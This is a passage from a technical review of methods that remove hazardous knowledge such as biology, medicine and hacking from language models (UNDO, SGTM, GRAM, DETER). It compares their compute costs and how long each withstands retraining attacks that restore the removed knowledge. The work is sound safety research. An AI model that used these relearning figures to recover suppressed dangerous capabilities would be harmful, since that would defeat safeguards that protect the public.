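Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the suppressed model after an attack and 1 is the never-taught model after the same attack. In the English–Korean models, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute used for rebuilding. In the arithmetic models, it improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55. At α = 0.6, rebuilding took about 35% of the pretraining corpus for the language models and 20% for the arithmetic models. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the never-taught model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute. In a LessWrong discussion, a critic and the team agreed that 50% robustness takes roughly 30% of the compute.

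Even these figures may understate the computation the method needs. The team counts compute in training steps, but each rebuilding step also has to run the teacher, which by the usual estimate adds about a third to the step's computation. Where batches are the same size, as in the arithmetic experiments, 60% of the steps therefore amounts to about 80% of the computation. For a model like O'Brien and colleagues', 20–35% of the corpus would be 110 to 190 billion tokens, more than twice the length of their mid-training stage.

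Lee and colleagues' test of UNDO on Gemma 2 2B shows that a model loses general ability when it is rebuilt with too little training. Google had trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, but the researchers could use only 300 million, or 0.015% as many, to repair it. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After rebuilding, it scored 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with 0.35 and 25% with 0.6, which is no better than guessing. They therefore used 0.25, without noise. The resulting model resisted retraining on bioweapons and hacking material better than models that had only been through RMU or MaxEnt. But after accounting for the loss of general ability, UNDO was about level with other robust unlearning methods.

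### What the damaged model should learn from

UNDO needs an unlearned teacher, and making one requires some forget-domain text. A developer who has only a filtered corpus might instead use the original model as the teacher and show it only filtered text. But the teacher's predictions can reveal the filtered-out topic even when the text doesn't mention it. In the LessWrong discussion, the team gives the example of a company with data centers in two places. If the filter removes every sentence about the first, the teacher still gives some probability to both when it reads a harmless sentence about the second, and the student learns about both.

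The team tried this kind of training in two preliminary experiments. It failed with simple children's stories, where the forget and retain texts probably appeared in similar contexts, and it worked with English and Korean, where the contexts were very different. Virology in a corpus full of cell biology seems more like the case of the children's stories.

The critic doubted that an unlearned teacher avoids the leak. The critic argued that RMU makes a model produce noise when it detects harmful text but barely changes its predictions on other text, so those predictions would leak just as much. The team expected small differences on harmless text to matter but had not tested this.

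A third option is to damage the original model's weights and then run an ordinary filtered continuation without a teacher, using the real next token as the target. Real text can't leak a teacher's knowledge, and each step takes less compute. But one correct token carries less information than a teacher's full set of probabilities, so rebuilding could take longer. Nobody seems to have tried this on a removed topic, although it needs only one change to the shortcut. In the nearest precedent, researchers reset the last layers of image classifiers, which then forgot much more than classifiers that kept their weights.

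In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account of the project, Lee argues that networks don't store capabilities in separate pieces, so removing one requires rebuilding much of the structure that supports it. He says that enough damage is necessary but doesn't guarantee success, and that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible. The critic guessed that noise aimed at the right weights could achieve near-perfect removal with 1% of pretraining compute. The team agreed that targeted noise was promising, but their experiments damaged the whole network evenly, so they don't show whether it would work.

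### Confining the topic to removable weights

If removal is hard because knowledge spreads through the network, developers can try to control where the network stores it. Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) directs the updates from chosen data to chosen weights, which developers can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* develops a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM.

SGTM reserves a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer for the forget domain. It then treats text in three ways:

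- When the model reads text labeled as forget domain, only the reserved weights learn from it.
- When it reads text labeled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- When it reads unlabeled text, all the weights learn as usual.

At the end of training, developers set the reserved weights to zero.

The researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Then they retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched an unfiltered model's. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million biology tokens, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each needed 92 million.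 An unfiltered model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

SGTM tolerates labeling mistakes, which is its main advantage over filtering. Once the reserved weights hold most of the topic, unlabeled text about it mainly updates those weights, so the knowledge still collects where developers can delete it. In a smaller model that was supposed to forget Spanish, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. The rest of the network learned only as much from this text as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

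SGTM slightly reduced general knowledge, as if the model had trained with about 5% less compute. This makes SGTM's resistance to retraining look a little better than it is. Its advantage disappeared in the later stages of retraining when it was compared with a weak-filter model that had trained less and had the same general loss.

SGTM can't simply start from a finished checkpoint, because masking determines where new learning goes, and in a finished model the topic is already spread through all the weights. The SGTM study mentions one method, Redirection for Erasing Memory, that is meant to move unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) instead applies its method, GRAM, during the original training run. GRAM isolates several topics at once, including virology and cybersecurity, in an 800-million-parameter model. In tests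 on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, it suppressed the unwanted ability more strongly as model size increased.

### Training against the topic

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the removed text in training. Its filter ranks documents by medical content and removes the top 20% of the corpus by token count. After every 50 ordinary steps on the remaining text, training includes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which raises the model's loss on them. This adds about 2% to the compute.

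Models trained from scratch were then retrained on PubMed papers until their loss on such papers matched an unfiltered model's. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens this took.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Token-level filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
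| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest models, DETER therefore needed 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining.

The filtered model's 0.10 million tokens amount to two or three training steps, which is hardly enough to learn medicine, so it seems to have learned mainly what PubMed papers look like. Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the models predicted correct answers to medical questions. When the 521-million-parameter filtered model caught up on PubMed, its loss on those answers was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, up from 1.37 before retraining. At the same point, DETER's loss was 2.32 above and the token filter's was 2.34 above. With longer retraining, DETER kept its lead on these questions over ordinary filtering but not over token-level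 filtering.

DETER also doesn't make a model behave as if it had never been taught the material. Before retraining, filtering had raised the largest model's loss on PubMed by 0.21, while DETER had raised it by 8.04. This is a removal fraction of about 38, with the filtered model as the never-taught standard. A higher initial loss also doesn't reliably indicate more resistance to retraining. In a test on 113-million-parameter models, Glarou and Jaggi let the ordinary and suppression steps share the optimizer's running averages. The loss on PubMed rose by 11 instead of 0.5, but retraining took almost exactly as long.

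DETER could in principle start from a finished checkpoint, since nothing in the procedure requires random starting weights. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test this, and their closest results are mixed. Models that began suppression 60% of the way through pretraining resisted retraining more than those that began at the start, but their knowledge of biology was damaged more. Starting at 60% also helped in a small model trained on unfiltered text, which had already learned medicine by then, but the trade-off with general ability was much worse.

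On the other hand, gradient ascent on a finished, filtered model with 521 million parameters increased the retraining needed by only 6%, while DETER increased it more than thirteenfold. DETER takes 50 ordinary training steps between suppression steps, but the finished model instead had a penalty for changing its predictions on ordinary text. The failure could therefore come from the missing steps or from starting too late. Adding a suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps of a filtered continuation would help show which, and would take only about 2% more compute than the continuation alone.

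### What each method costs

The retraining results below come from different models, topics and attacks, so they are comparable only where a cell gives its own reference figure. The compute for UNDO is measured in training steps and excludes the teacher's compute.

| Method | Starts from | Needs | Share of pretraining compute | Under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered continuation | Finished model | Filtered text | 0.2% for 1 billion tokens and 9% for 50 billion, in a 550-billion-token run | Not tested against a never-taught model |
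| RMU or circuit breaking | Finished model | Small sets of forget and retain text | Under 1% for RMU in the English–Korean models | Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking; RMU lasted 13 million tokens, compared with 85–92 million for filtering |
| UNDO, partial damage | Finished model | Unlearned teacher and a large corpus | About 30% | About half the robustness of a never-taught model |
| UNDO, strongest settings | Finished model | Unlearned teacher and most of the corpus | 60–80% | Matched a never-taught model |
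| Filtering from scratch | Random weights | Filter for the whole corpus | 100%, plus about 1% for the filter | Resisted 305 million tokens of biology papers |
| SGTM | Random weights | Reserved weights and labels for part of the corpus | About 105% | 92 million tokens, the same as strict filtering |
| DETER | Random weights | Filter and some of the removed text | About 102% | 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering |
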